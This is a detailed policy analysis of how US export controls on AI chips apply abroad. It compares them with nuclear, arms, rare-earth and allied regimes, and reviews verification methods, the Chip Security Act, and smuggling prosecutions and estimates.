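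The *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1996) covers an item once it enters the buyer's territory, but only if the supplying side has announced the transfer in writing and the receiving side has acknowledged it. Both governments therefore have a record from the start. An H100 becomes subject to the EAR without any such exchange, and the government of the country where it is installed may not know it is there.

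A Belgian utility that receives US uranium can use it only for peaceful purposes. An enrichment plant may raise the uranium's share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to 20 percent. Enriching it further requires written conditions agreed by the United States and Euratom. Reprocessing, which separates plutonium and leftover uranium from used fuel, is allowed only at facilities on an agreed list, and shipments to countries outside Euratom must follow an agreed procedure.

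The United Kingdom negotiated its own nuclear agreement with Washington as it prepared to leave Euratom. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018) prohibits reprocessing without written consent but grants that consent in advance for listed facilities, so a British operator does not have to ask Washington about each batch of fuel. The equivalent for chips would be a list of approved data centers that could take on Chinese customers without a separate license for each one.

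The agreements also cover material produced with supplied items. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel as a reactor runs, and the Euratom agreement covers that plutonium if either the uranium was American or the reactor was supplied under the agreement. The second case resembles the foreign direct product rule because controls extend from equipment to its output, as they did under BIS's former rule on AI model weights.

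The Euratom agreement specifies when its conditions end. Material is no longer covered once the parties determine that it has left the receiving side's jurisdiction, is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards, or cannot practically be recovered. Equipment is no longer covered once it is unusable for nuclear purposes. The EAR have no comparable provision, even for a US-origin chip that is broken or too slow to be useful.

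Section 123 requires a partner to guarantee that safeguards on supplied material will continue even if its agreement ends. The Euratom agreement runs for 30 years with possible five-year extensions, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. The Official Journal of the European Communities gives 11 April 2026 as the end of the first period.

The partner does most of the daily enforcement. Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect nuclear plants in Europe and check their accounts. In Australia, the government's safeguards office keeps an inventory of foreign-obligated material, which carries conditions from a supplier country. The office also reports on the material's movements within Australia, according to *Output 1.3*, a report by the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. One of the report's examples is the fuel for a research reactor that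 helps make medical isotopes.

This arrangement gives the supplier information about domestic use that BIS lacks for chips. But it depends on a treaty, a small number of licensed facilities, and governments that already track nuclear material for their own reasons. BIS has no such arrangement for data centers, which are more numerous and often belong to companies that their governments do not license.

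### Mixing uranium, and mixing computing power

Nuclear plants routinely mix uranium from several countries. Nobody can tell afterward which atoms came from the United States, so governments use two accounting principles. The Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* explains how they apply to Australian uranium.

Under the equivalence principle, when obligated material loses its separate identity, an equal quantity of the same type takes over its obligations. Bank deposits work similarly, since depositors expect the right balance but not the same notes they paid in. Under the proportionality principle, if obligated material makes up a certain share of a process's input, the same share of the output is obligated.

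Suppose an enrichment plant in the Netherlands receives 60 tonnes of US-obligated natural uranium and 40 tonnes with no foreign obligations. It separates the 100 tonnes into enriched uranium for fuel and leftover depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235.

| Material | Share of uranium-235 | US-obligated | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium going in | 0.711% | 60 tonnes | 40 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
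| Enriched uranium coming out | 4.86% | 6 tonnes | 4 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium coming out | 0.25% | 54 tonnes | 36 tonnes | 90 tonnes |

If a European reactor with no US obligations of its own then burns the 10 tonnes of fuel, about 1 percent of the spent fuel will be plutonium. That is roughly 100 kilograms, of which 60 are US-obligated.

The plant cannot assign the whole US obligation to the depleted uranium and sell the fuel as free of conditions. Equivalence applies only within a category, so natural or depleted uranium cannot substitute for enriched uranium. Within a category, the Euratom agreement provides for international exchanges of obligations, in which two owners can swap the conditions on equal amounts of the same material without moving the material.

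Mixing therefore never removes the obligation, which still covers 60 tonnes however much other uranium the plant adds. Under the de minimis rule in the EAR, by contrast, a foreign manufacturer can add enough non-US content to take the product out of US jurisdiction.

A data center can identify its chips without these principles because each H100 has a serial number, but it mixes the work they do. A program that distributes jobs across a pool may run part of a customer's job on a covered chip and the next part on an uncovered one.

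Suppose a data center in Johor pools 1,000 H100s with 2,000 uncovered chips, each with one-eighth of an H100's TPP, or 1,979. The H100s supply 15,832,000 TPP and the uncovered chips 3,958,000, so covered chips account for 80 percent of the 19,790,000 total. A customer in Shenzhen uses 70 percent of the pool, or 13,853,000 TPP. Assume that only covered chips count toward the 12,000,000 threshold in the November 2026 rule.

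| Way of counting | H100s the customer uses | Covered TPP | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its jobs run on the uncovered chips first | 625 | 9,895,000 | No |
| Proportional share of the pool | 700 | 11,082,400 | No |
| Its jobs run on the H100s first | 875 | 13,853,000 | Yes |

The customer receives the same total computing power in all three cases. Under proportionality, BIS would not have to find out which chip ran which job, and the operator could not choose the most favorable count afterward. An operator could still reduce the covered share by adding uncovered chips to the pool. If the customer's total stayed at 13,853,000 TPP, each addition would lower the number of H100s attributed to the customer.

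Equivalence is harder to apply to chips. Two lots of uranium with the same enrichment are interchangeable for accounting purposes, but eight slow chips with the combined TPP of an H100 are not a full substitute for one, because they have to exchange more data with one another, which slows the training of a large model. A sensible rule would therefore allow exchanges only between similar chips. For example, if 500 of a provider's 2,000 H100s came under a license that excluded certain customers, the provider could reserve any 500 H100s for customers the license allows, without tracking the original 500.

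### US parts in foreign weapons and satellites

The State Department controls weapons and military equipment through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). An item on the Munitions List remains under these regulations after a foreign company builds it into a product not on the list. Export lawyers call this the see-through rule, because the department looks through the finished product to the American part inside. The rule has no general minimum value, so a $500 part can bring a $100 million aircraft under US control.

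The rule also applies within a foreign country. A holder there generally needs the State Department's written approval before passing the product to a new end user or putting it to a new end use. Transfers among NATO members and a few other allies are exempt in some cases. If a company in Spain sells a drone with an ITAR-controlled sensor to another Spanish company, it normally needs that approval first. Under the less strict EAR, reselling a server with AI chips requires a license only if another provision requires one.

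Boeing sold commercial airliners abroad, including to China, with a flight instrument that contained a small gyroscope chip also used in missiles. In the early 2000s, the State Department treated the chip as a controlled military item even though the aircraft were civilian. Boeing paid $15 million in 2006 to settle the case.

The department enforces the rule mainly through its approvals and through penalties on companies that need access to American parts. It also runs a program called Blue Lantern, in which embassy staff check on end users, usually with the host government's cooperation. The department has no equivalent of the joint accounts that governments keep for nuclear material.

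Foreign manufacturers can avoid these rules by not using American parts. The best-known example is in satellites. Congress moved commercial satellites to the Munitions List in 1999, after two American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, then offered communications satellites that it described as free of ITAR parts. Chinese rockets launched several of them, including Chinasat 6B in 2007. The US could not have permitted such a launch for a satellite with ITAR parts.

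This shows that at least one large manufacturer changed its design because of the rule. The amount of business the United States lost is disputed. The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade group, said in 2012 that the US share of satellite exports had fallen from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. It estimated the lost revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory, companies attributed about $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales to the ITAR between 2003 and 2006, or less than $600 million a year.

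The two estimates measure different things, and both probably overstate the rule's effect. Operators worldwide ordered only about 20 large commercial satellites a year, so a few contracts could shift market shares a lot. European manufacturers had also become stronger competitors with government support, and demand collapsed after the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. The companies in the survey wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to estimate high. Congress and the administration nevertheless accepted that the rule had done damage, and in 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list but kept the ban on sending them to China.

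Avoiding the controlled parts was also harder than expected. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American manufacturer of electronics for use in space, agreed to an $8 million settlement with the State Department after exporting controlled components under the wrong classification. Some of them had ended up in the supposedly ITAR-free satellites. Thales Alenia Space blamed its American suppliers and stopped offering the line. A foreign manufacturer that tries to avoid US content can thus fail because it relies on what its suppliers say about the parts.

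Buyers of AI chips have a similar incentive to avoid US products, but far fewer ways to act on it. A satellite manufacturer could replace an American component with a European one, but a chip designer trying to escape section 734.9(h) would need both a foundry and design software outside that section's reach. Few such foundries exist for advanced chips, if any. The companies with the strongest reason to build them are in China, where the government is already funding the work.

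### China's rule on rare earths

On 9 October 2025 China announced that it would control certain products that foreign companies make outside China using rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and electronics. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply of rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

The rule is MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). It would require foreign companies to get a permit from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) before they export three kinds of item to another country outside China:

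- foreign-made magnets, magnet parts and sputtering targets (material that manufacturers use to deposit thin films on chips) in which listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1 percent of the value;
- listed items that foreign companies produce with certain technologies for mining, refining and recycling rare earths or making magnets; and
- listed items that come from China itself.

CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* calls the first test a de minimis rule and the second a foreign direct product rule, the terms used in US law. In the English translation of the second test, "originally produced in China" describes the rare earths, but the law firm reads the test as depending on Chinese technology, which fits the comparison with the US rule better.

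A small amount of Chinese material can be enough to reach the 0.1 percent limit. Suppose a company in Japan makes a magnet module that sells for $400 and contains $0.60 of Chinese dysprosium, a metal that helps magnets withstand heat. The dysprosium accounts for 0.15 percent of the value, so the company would need a Chinese permit to send the module to a customer in Germany. If the German company builds it into a $2,000 pump, the share falls to 0.03 percent, below the limit. China's limit is 250 times lower than the usual 25 percent in the EAR, but China counts only the listed rare earths, which are cheap compared with the products they go into, while the US calculation can include expensive components.

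A finished processor such as an H100 is not on the list, but some of the materials for making one are. If a Japanese company wanted to send a sputtering target with Chinese terbium to a foundry in Taiwan for 14-nanometer or smaller chips, MOFCOM would decide case by case whether to allow it. The same would apply to products for AI research with potential military uses. MOFCOM would in principle refuse applications for military users or purposes. For emergency medical shipments, exporters would only need to notify the ministry within 10 working days after export.

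The permit requirement does not cover domestic use. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes it as covering shipments from one country or region outside China to another. The German company could therefore resell the module within Germany without a permit, and the buyer could use it there as it liked. The EAR is broader and can require a license for a resale inside one country.

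A declaration would follow the goods into the domestic market, though. On MOFCOM's template, the seller states what percentage of the item's value consists of controlled Chinese rare earths and notifies the buyer that it must obtain a permit before exporting the item. The buyer has to pass on the same declaration when it sells. A year later, BIS adopted a comparable notice for AI chips, without the percentage. The Chinese system would work only if every seller in the chain filled in the form correctly, because a buyer cannot tell by looking at a magnet where its dysprosium came from.

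MOFCOM cannot inspect a German factory without Germany's permission. Its main leverage is the supply of rare earths, as BIS's is the supply of advanced chips. According to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce the scope of rare earth items subject to this* (2025), the ministry defended rare earth controls as "an internationally common practice". In May 2025, it had objected to BIS's guidance on using Huawei's Ascend chips abroad.

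In November 2025, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year. The first two tests of Notice 61 were due to take effect on 1 December, so they have never applied. The third, on items from China itself, had been in force for about a month.

On 9 November 2026 the ministry extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). If China and the United States do not agree to extend it again, foreign companies could face all three tests that month. Even if China withdrew the notice, the ministry would still have the power to require licenses for transfers between foreign parties outside China. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) traces that power to Article 49 of China's 2024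 regulations on dual-use items, which are goods with both civilian and military uses.

The suspension does not cover all of China's controls. According to Global Rift, exporters in China still need a license for seven other rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, under rules from April 2025. China has also paused until 27 January 2027 a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In VOA's *China extends suspension of its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organization, notes that the general licensing requirements and the ban on sales to the US military remain. When China introduced these bans in December 2024, it also threatened to hold people in other countries liable for passing the goods on to American buyers.

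### What allied governments can control

If other countries had rules like the EAR, BIS would have less need to apply its own rules abroad. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, compared the laws of several allies for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization. They found that no ally had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Allies can generally put advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on their own control lists, and the Netherlands and Japan have done so for equipment. But their controls apply to items leaving their own territory, and they have little power over what a foreign company later does with those items.

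Japan's experience shows the weakness of export controls that apply only when goods cross a border. In 2019 it required individual licenses for exports to South Korea of three groups of chemicals used in making chips. According to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, Japanese companies moved production of these chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea. The goods no longer crossed the Japanese border, so the license requirement no longer applied. Under a rule like section 734.9, Japan could have required a license because the plants used Japanese technology.

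Allies also have fewer ways to restrict particular customers and uses. In early 2025 the European Union had no equivalent of the Entity List and relied on sanctions, which need the agreement of all member states. Japan's list covered companies linked to weapons of mass destruction, while South Korea's was based on United Nations sanctions. Taiwan had a broader list, to which it added Huawei and the Chinese chip foundry SMIC in June 2025.

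European controls on end uses and services mainly concern weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and cyber surveillance. A Swedish data center that rents 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai carmaker would ordinarily not be covered, although it needs a US license. Sweden could pass a domestic law to control such rentals, but its existing export law would not be enough.

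Most dual-use goods move between EU member states without a license, except the especially sensitive items in Annex IV of the EU's dual-use regulation. If a company moves servers with H100s from Frankfurt to Warsaw, EU law treats this much like a domestic move, unless the servers are in Annex IV. Under the EAR, the same move is a reexport from Germany to Poland, and the owner needs a US license if the Warsaw data center serves restricted companies above the threshold.

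The United States accepted a different arrangement for nuclear material in its agreement with Euratom. Neither side may use the agreement to impede the free movement of material and equipment within the Community, so US-obligated uranium can go from Germany to Poland without US consent. US conditions still apply to the uranium, and European authorities continue to account for it. BIS could also treat the European Union as one territory for chips, but it would first need some confidence that European governments would monitor data centers in a comparable way.

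Congress has considered pressing allies to adopt their own controls. In June 2026 Representative Michael Baumgartner proposed an amendment that covers chipmaking equipment but not AI chips. It would require the administration to ask allied governments to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of the equipment to important Chinese factories. If they did not do so within 240 days, with one possible delay of up to 60 days, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their equipment. The department could lift those controls once an ally had equivalent rules. BIS took a similar approach in December 2024, when it applied the foreign direct product rule to certain South Korean products because it considered South Korea's controls insufficient.

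### Malaysia's permit for onward shipment

Malaysia is not a formal US ally, and its government has to balance American suppliers against Chinese customers. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that companies would immediately need a strategic trade permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or send them through Malaysia to another country. The ministry relied on a catch-all provision in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires at least 30 days' notice before a shipment of unlisted goods if the sender knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse them.

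Read literally, Malaysia's announcement on chips of "US origin" would miss most of Nvidia's chips, since H100s are usually considered Taiwanese. The ministry evidently meant chips from American companies, but an exporter accused of shipping H100s without a permit could argue in court that they are not of US origin.

The permit applies only when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it. The table compares it with the US license requirement since 19 November 2026, assuming that Malaysia treats H100s as US-origin chips and that the owner and buyers have no US headquarters or parent.

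| What the owner in Johor does with its H100s | Malaysian permit | US license |
|---|---|---|
| Sends them to a buyer in Singapore | Needed | Needed |
| Sells them to another company in Malaysia | Not needed | Needed |
| Moves them to its own site in Penang for the same work | Not needed | Not needed |
| Rents 1,000 of them to a new customer in Shenzhen | Not needed | Needed |

In the first case, Malaysian customs officers can stop the truck before it crosses to Singapore, which BIS has no power to do. In the second and fourth cases, the chips stay in Malaysia, and its officials would have no Malaysian permit rule to apply.

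## Proving where a chip came from and how it is used

To apply any of these rules to a chip in Johor, an official has to know where it came from, where it is now, who holds it, who uses it, and for what. For each of these facts, the table gives an example of a US rule that depends on it.

| Question | Rule that depends on it | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the chip come from? | The foreign direct product rule | Model, serial number, foundry records |
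| Where is it now? | The license for moving chips from Malaysia to Singapore | Inventories, inspections, location checks |
| Who holds it? | The license for a resale within Malaysia | Invoices, ownership records |
| Who uses it, and for what? | The November 2026 limit on service to restricted companies | Contracts, allocation logs, customer checks |

Origin is the easiest of the four to prove for most AI chips. An H100's serial number can be matched to Nvidia's records, and its model is usually enough to show that it is subject to the EAR. The other three can change after the sale, and the manufacturer may not find out.

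### Shipping records and customers' statements

Nvidia sells some chips directly to users, and others through server manufacturers, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine how far records can trace a chip through these channels in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Exporters must file shipment details electronically with the US government before goods leave the country. These filings show how many chips a customer has received over time, but not how many it still has. BIS's general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs, although foreign data centers in one preapproval program must keep them and report twice a year.

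An auditor could pick chips at random and compare the license, invoice, air waybill and warehouse receipt for each one. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low because documents can be forged. They would limit it to direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries, since tracing later resales would require access to foreign companies' records. The law still covers those resales. Avellar and Grunewald quote a US government notice to foreign companies that "the law follows the goods", so a reseller in Penang is liable for an unlicensed sale even if no American auditor can inspect its records.

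Sellers also ask buyers to sign statements about who will use the chips and for what. Sellers can check these against company registers and published accounts. A small biology laboratory that orders thousands of AI chips should attract questions, but a front company with a plausible line of business may not. Ownership checks can also miss problems, because they depend on the quality of the seller's data and describe the buyer only on the day of the sale. A Chinese group could acquire the buyer a year later.

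BIS gets some information from suppliers. Foundries must report every quarter on certain chip designers they work for, and since November 2026 BIS has expected chip sellers to ask data centers who owns their customers.

### Inspections

An inspector can visit a data center and compare the serial numbers there with the list of chips that should be present. The inspector does not need to check every chip. If 100 of a site's 1,000 H100s are missing, a random sample of 30 from the list has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 10 are missing, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Without a reliable list, the inspector may miss both large and small losses.

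Serial numbers alone are not enough. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro, including an executive, over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the defendants set out non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify the identity of the people who receive them and to test whether the equipment runs.

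Inspections by live video cost less but are easier to fake. Another proposal is to select chips at random and have their owners send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If a chip reaches the embassy in Kuala Lumpur on time, it was probably already in Malaysia. Removing a few chips should be a small burden, because data centers already replace faulty ones. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at an American supercomputing center, about 0.45 percent were replaced each year.

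To run such a program, BIS would need a register of serial numbers and current owners. Avellar and Grunewald propose creating one but concede that some foreign resellers and governments may not cooperate.

### Measuring what a customer uses

An inspector can count every H100 in Johor without learning who is using them. That information is in the provider's contracts, bills and allocation logs. The allocation logs record which chips each customer's jobs ran on.

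Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the total computing work each customer has received, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

This total grows with time, unlike the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Suppose one Shenzhen company rents 758 H100s for 30 days and another rents 379 for 60 days. Both use 545,760 chip-hours and, at the same utilization, do the same amount of work, but only the first exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. To prove compliance, an operator therefore has to record how many chips each customer could use at once, because a monthly bill in chip-hours does not show this.

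Applying BIS's reading of its 2023 rule also requires knowing the customer's share of the data center. BIS considers a restricted company the primary user if its share exceeds 50 percent. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of new business, but a limit on new business does not guarantee the same share of the whole site.

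Logs identify the account holder, who may be working for someone else. A customer can also use several providers, each of which sees only part of the activity. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described it as impossible at the time to know where a chip was, or who owned it, after export. The method that has since advanced furthest uses the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return:

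1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message that it could not have predicted.
2. The chip answers with a code that it calculates from a secret key stored inside it. Each chip has its own key, so the code shows which chip answered.
3. The landmark measures the time between sending the message and receiving the answer.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so the greatest possible distance is:

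distance in km = 200 × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds places the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip could be much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. The table shows what round-trip times to a landmark in Singapore could establish about a chip's location.

| Round trip | Greatest distance | Where the chip could be |
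|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | Singapore, Johor or nearby Indonesian islands |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | Anywhere in peninsular Malaysia, or parts of Indonesia and Thailand, but not mainland China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Much of Southeast Asia, or southern China including Shenzhen |

So a fast answer is good evidence that a chip is not in China, but it does not always identify the country. Even the one-millisecond answer cannot show whether someone has moved the chip from Johor to Singapore, which requires a US license.

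Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical method that uses earlier measurements from each landmark to estimate the most likely location. Locating chips near the border of a controlled country takes more accuracy. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive the chip's reply in less than about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a location across the border.

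The chip also has to be running and connected. A chip that is in a crate or warehouse, broken, or on an isolated network cannot respond, so a missing response is a reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling. Anyone who controls the network connection or the landmark can distort the measurement. Avellar and Grunewald recommend many landmarks near high-risk countries and a register of where each chip should be. Despite these limits, they rate the method as highly effective, though that judgment does not come from empirical testing. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware (the software built into the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks.

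The test does not identify the customer, because a chip in Johor responds just as quickly whether its user is a Malaysian hospital or a company in Shenzhen.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced a version of this technology in 2025 and now calls it Fleet Intelligence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install a program on their servers that sends data to an Nvidia cloud service. The software works with the H100's generation of chips and the next two, but only the newer two can confirm their identity to it cryptographically. The evidence for an H100's reported location is therefore weaker than the evidence for a B200's.

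The program was voluntary at first. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it a poor control on smuggling, because operators could decline to take part. Nvidia then required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they want official partner status, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that all neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to install the software, but it gave no starting date.

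The software covers more than 100,000 data center processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but has not disclosed penalties for customers that don't comply. Its strongest sanction would probably be refusing to supply them with more chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Congress may soon require checks of this kind. The first Senate version of the Chip Security Act, from May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the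 company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but the company's November announcement makes his account more credible.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill unanimously in March 2026. On 28 June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. Under Huizenga's amendment, the Secretary of Commerce would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered data center chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to make it possible to verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a country under a US arms embargo or another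 country the Secretary names. Any of these could qualify:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another reliable entity that it still controls all the chips and can account for them;
- location checks by signal delay; or
- another method that the Secretary considers reliable.

The requirement could vary by region and company, so an American cloud provider might only have to certify its inventory while a Malaysian one has to run location checks. BIS has no register of exported chips, and the Secretary would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each one's location and current user.

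If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the requirement would be due by December 2027. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, criticizes the slower timetable in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which would give an owner time to prepare, rather than random ones. The Secretary could fix the inspection problem by regulation. Another change between March and June weakened the bill. The committee's version required a rule on reporting to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, whereas Huizenga's says the rule "may" include such a duty.

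The act concerns the location of chips, so renting 1,000 H100s in Johor to a customer in Shenzhen would not count as a diversion. It also does not cover chips already abroad until someone reexports or transfers them. If BIS's broad reading of "transfer (in-country)" holds, a data center in Oslo could trigger the requirement by taking on a large Chinese customer.

The House passed its defense bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The final version depends on negotiations with the Senate. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* quotes unnamed people who said that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act in the final version, and that the text had changed only minimally. As of 4 December,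 Congress had neither released nor passed the final bill.

The package is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which covers Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centers. Congress could therefore strengthen the legal basis of the November 2026 rule even if the separate Remote Access Security Act lapses.

### Identical chips sold in the United States

Whether a chip in Texas would carry the same mechanism as an exported chip depends on which mechanism the Secretary chooses. An audit or a signed statement adds nothing to the chip. A location check needs firmware and a secret key, and Nvidia builds the key into its recent chips wherever it sells them. Nvidia could install the location firmware only on exported chips, but one version for all chips would probably be simpler. A data center in Texas might then own chips that could answer a location check, although no law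 requires them to.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group, criticized the earlier Senate bill in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. It argues that an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could locate chips in American government and military systems, or even disable them. Huizenga's version partly addresses this concern, since it does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geographic lock, physical changes to hardware or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security. The mechanism could still contain an unintended flaw.

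The amendment also says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to apply its requirements to covered chips in the United States. It therefore provides no basis for a domestic requirement, though it does not bar one under another law. Nvidia's November mandate likewise covers only foreign neoclouds, so an owner in Texas does not have to install Fleet Intelligence.

Leaving out domestic chips makes smuggling from the United States harder to detect. In the Hao Global case in Texas, the chips passed through American warehouses. A dealer who buys H100s in the United States and secretly sends them abroad will not ask for a check, so the chips will leave without an active one.

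### Smuggling estimates and prosecutions

There is no reliable count of the chips smuggled to China. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, a rate broadly in line with the median estimate. Both figures depend heavily on sellers' claims and assumptions about how much of the trade is visible.

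Investigators can document far less. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit that studies illicit trade, identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, which would be fewer than 450 chips at the same price. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation in the United States and Singapore. That sum covers what the company bought, not what went to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia counted all its processors at Megaspeed's sites. An accurate count would answer the smuggling accusation but would not establish who used the chips.

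The main prosecutions also vary widely in size. The table combines Justice Department announcements with a House committee's summary of the 2026 charges, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

| Announced | Case | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two people in California charged over shipments to China through other countries | Tens of millions of dollars |
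| November 2025 | Several people charged over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia | About 400 A100s, the model before the H100 |
| December 2025 | Hao Global and its owner plead guilty in Texas | At least $160 million |
| March 2026 | Three men affiliated with Super Micro charged in New York | Billions of dollars |

Only the Texas defendants had admitted guilt when the department announced their case. If the New York charges are true, that scheme involved more money than the other three combined.

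### BIS's capacity to check

BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2025 for all its export control work. Fist and Grunewald noted in 2023 that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than twice the roughly $191 million it received in 2025. Avellar and Grunewald believe that even this would not close the gap, which they attribute to outdated technology as well as a lack of money. They propose that accredited private auditors do much of the checking, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

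The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research organization that favors stricter controls, argues that BIS has also left its rules unclear. BIS did not clarify until 31 May 2026 that the license requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still applied after the AI Diffusion Rule ended. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) treats that clarification as evidence that American companies may have sold to such subsidiaries without licenses for over a year. "Admits" is FDD's word, not BIS's, but BIS did assure operators that they could keep using chips they already had, which suggests it thought some such sales had taken place.

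### Malaysia's disclosure duty

A host government could collect much of the missing information itself. On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans to make data centers disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and the number of AI processors they import. He said the aim was to ensure that US-restricted chips entered Malaysia for domestic use, not re-export (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

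The duty is not yet law. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that it would cover only processors subject to US export controls, and that the government expects to introduce a data center bill in 2027. Unlike the existing export permit, the duty would apply to activity inside Malaysia, but whether it covered a given chip would depend on how Washington classifies that chip.

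Officials have little information about who buys the chips or uses them. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, Johari told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said he had asked the United States for a list of buyers. His ministry also had no details of data centers' customers in China. Operators have not had to provide them before, and most have confidentiality agreements with their clients.

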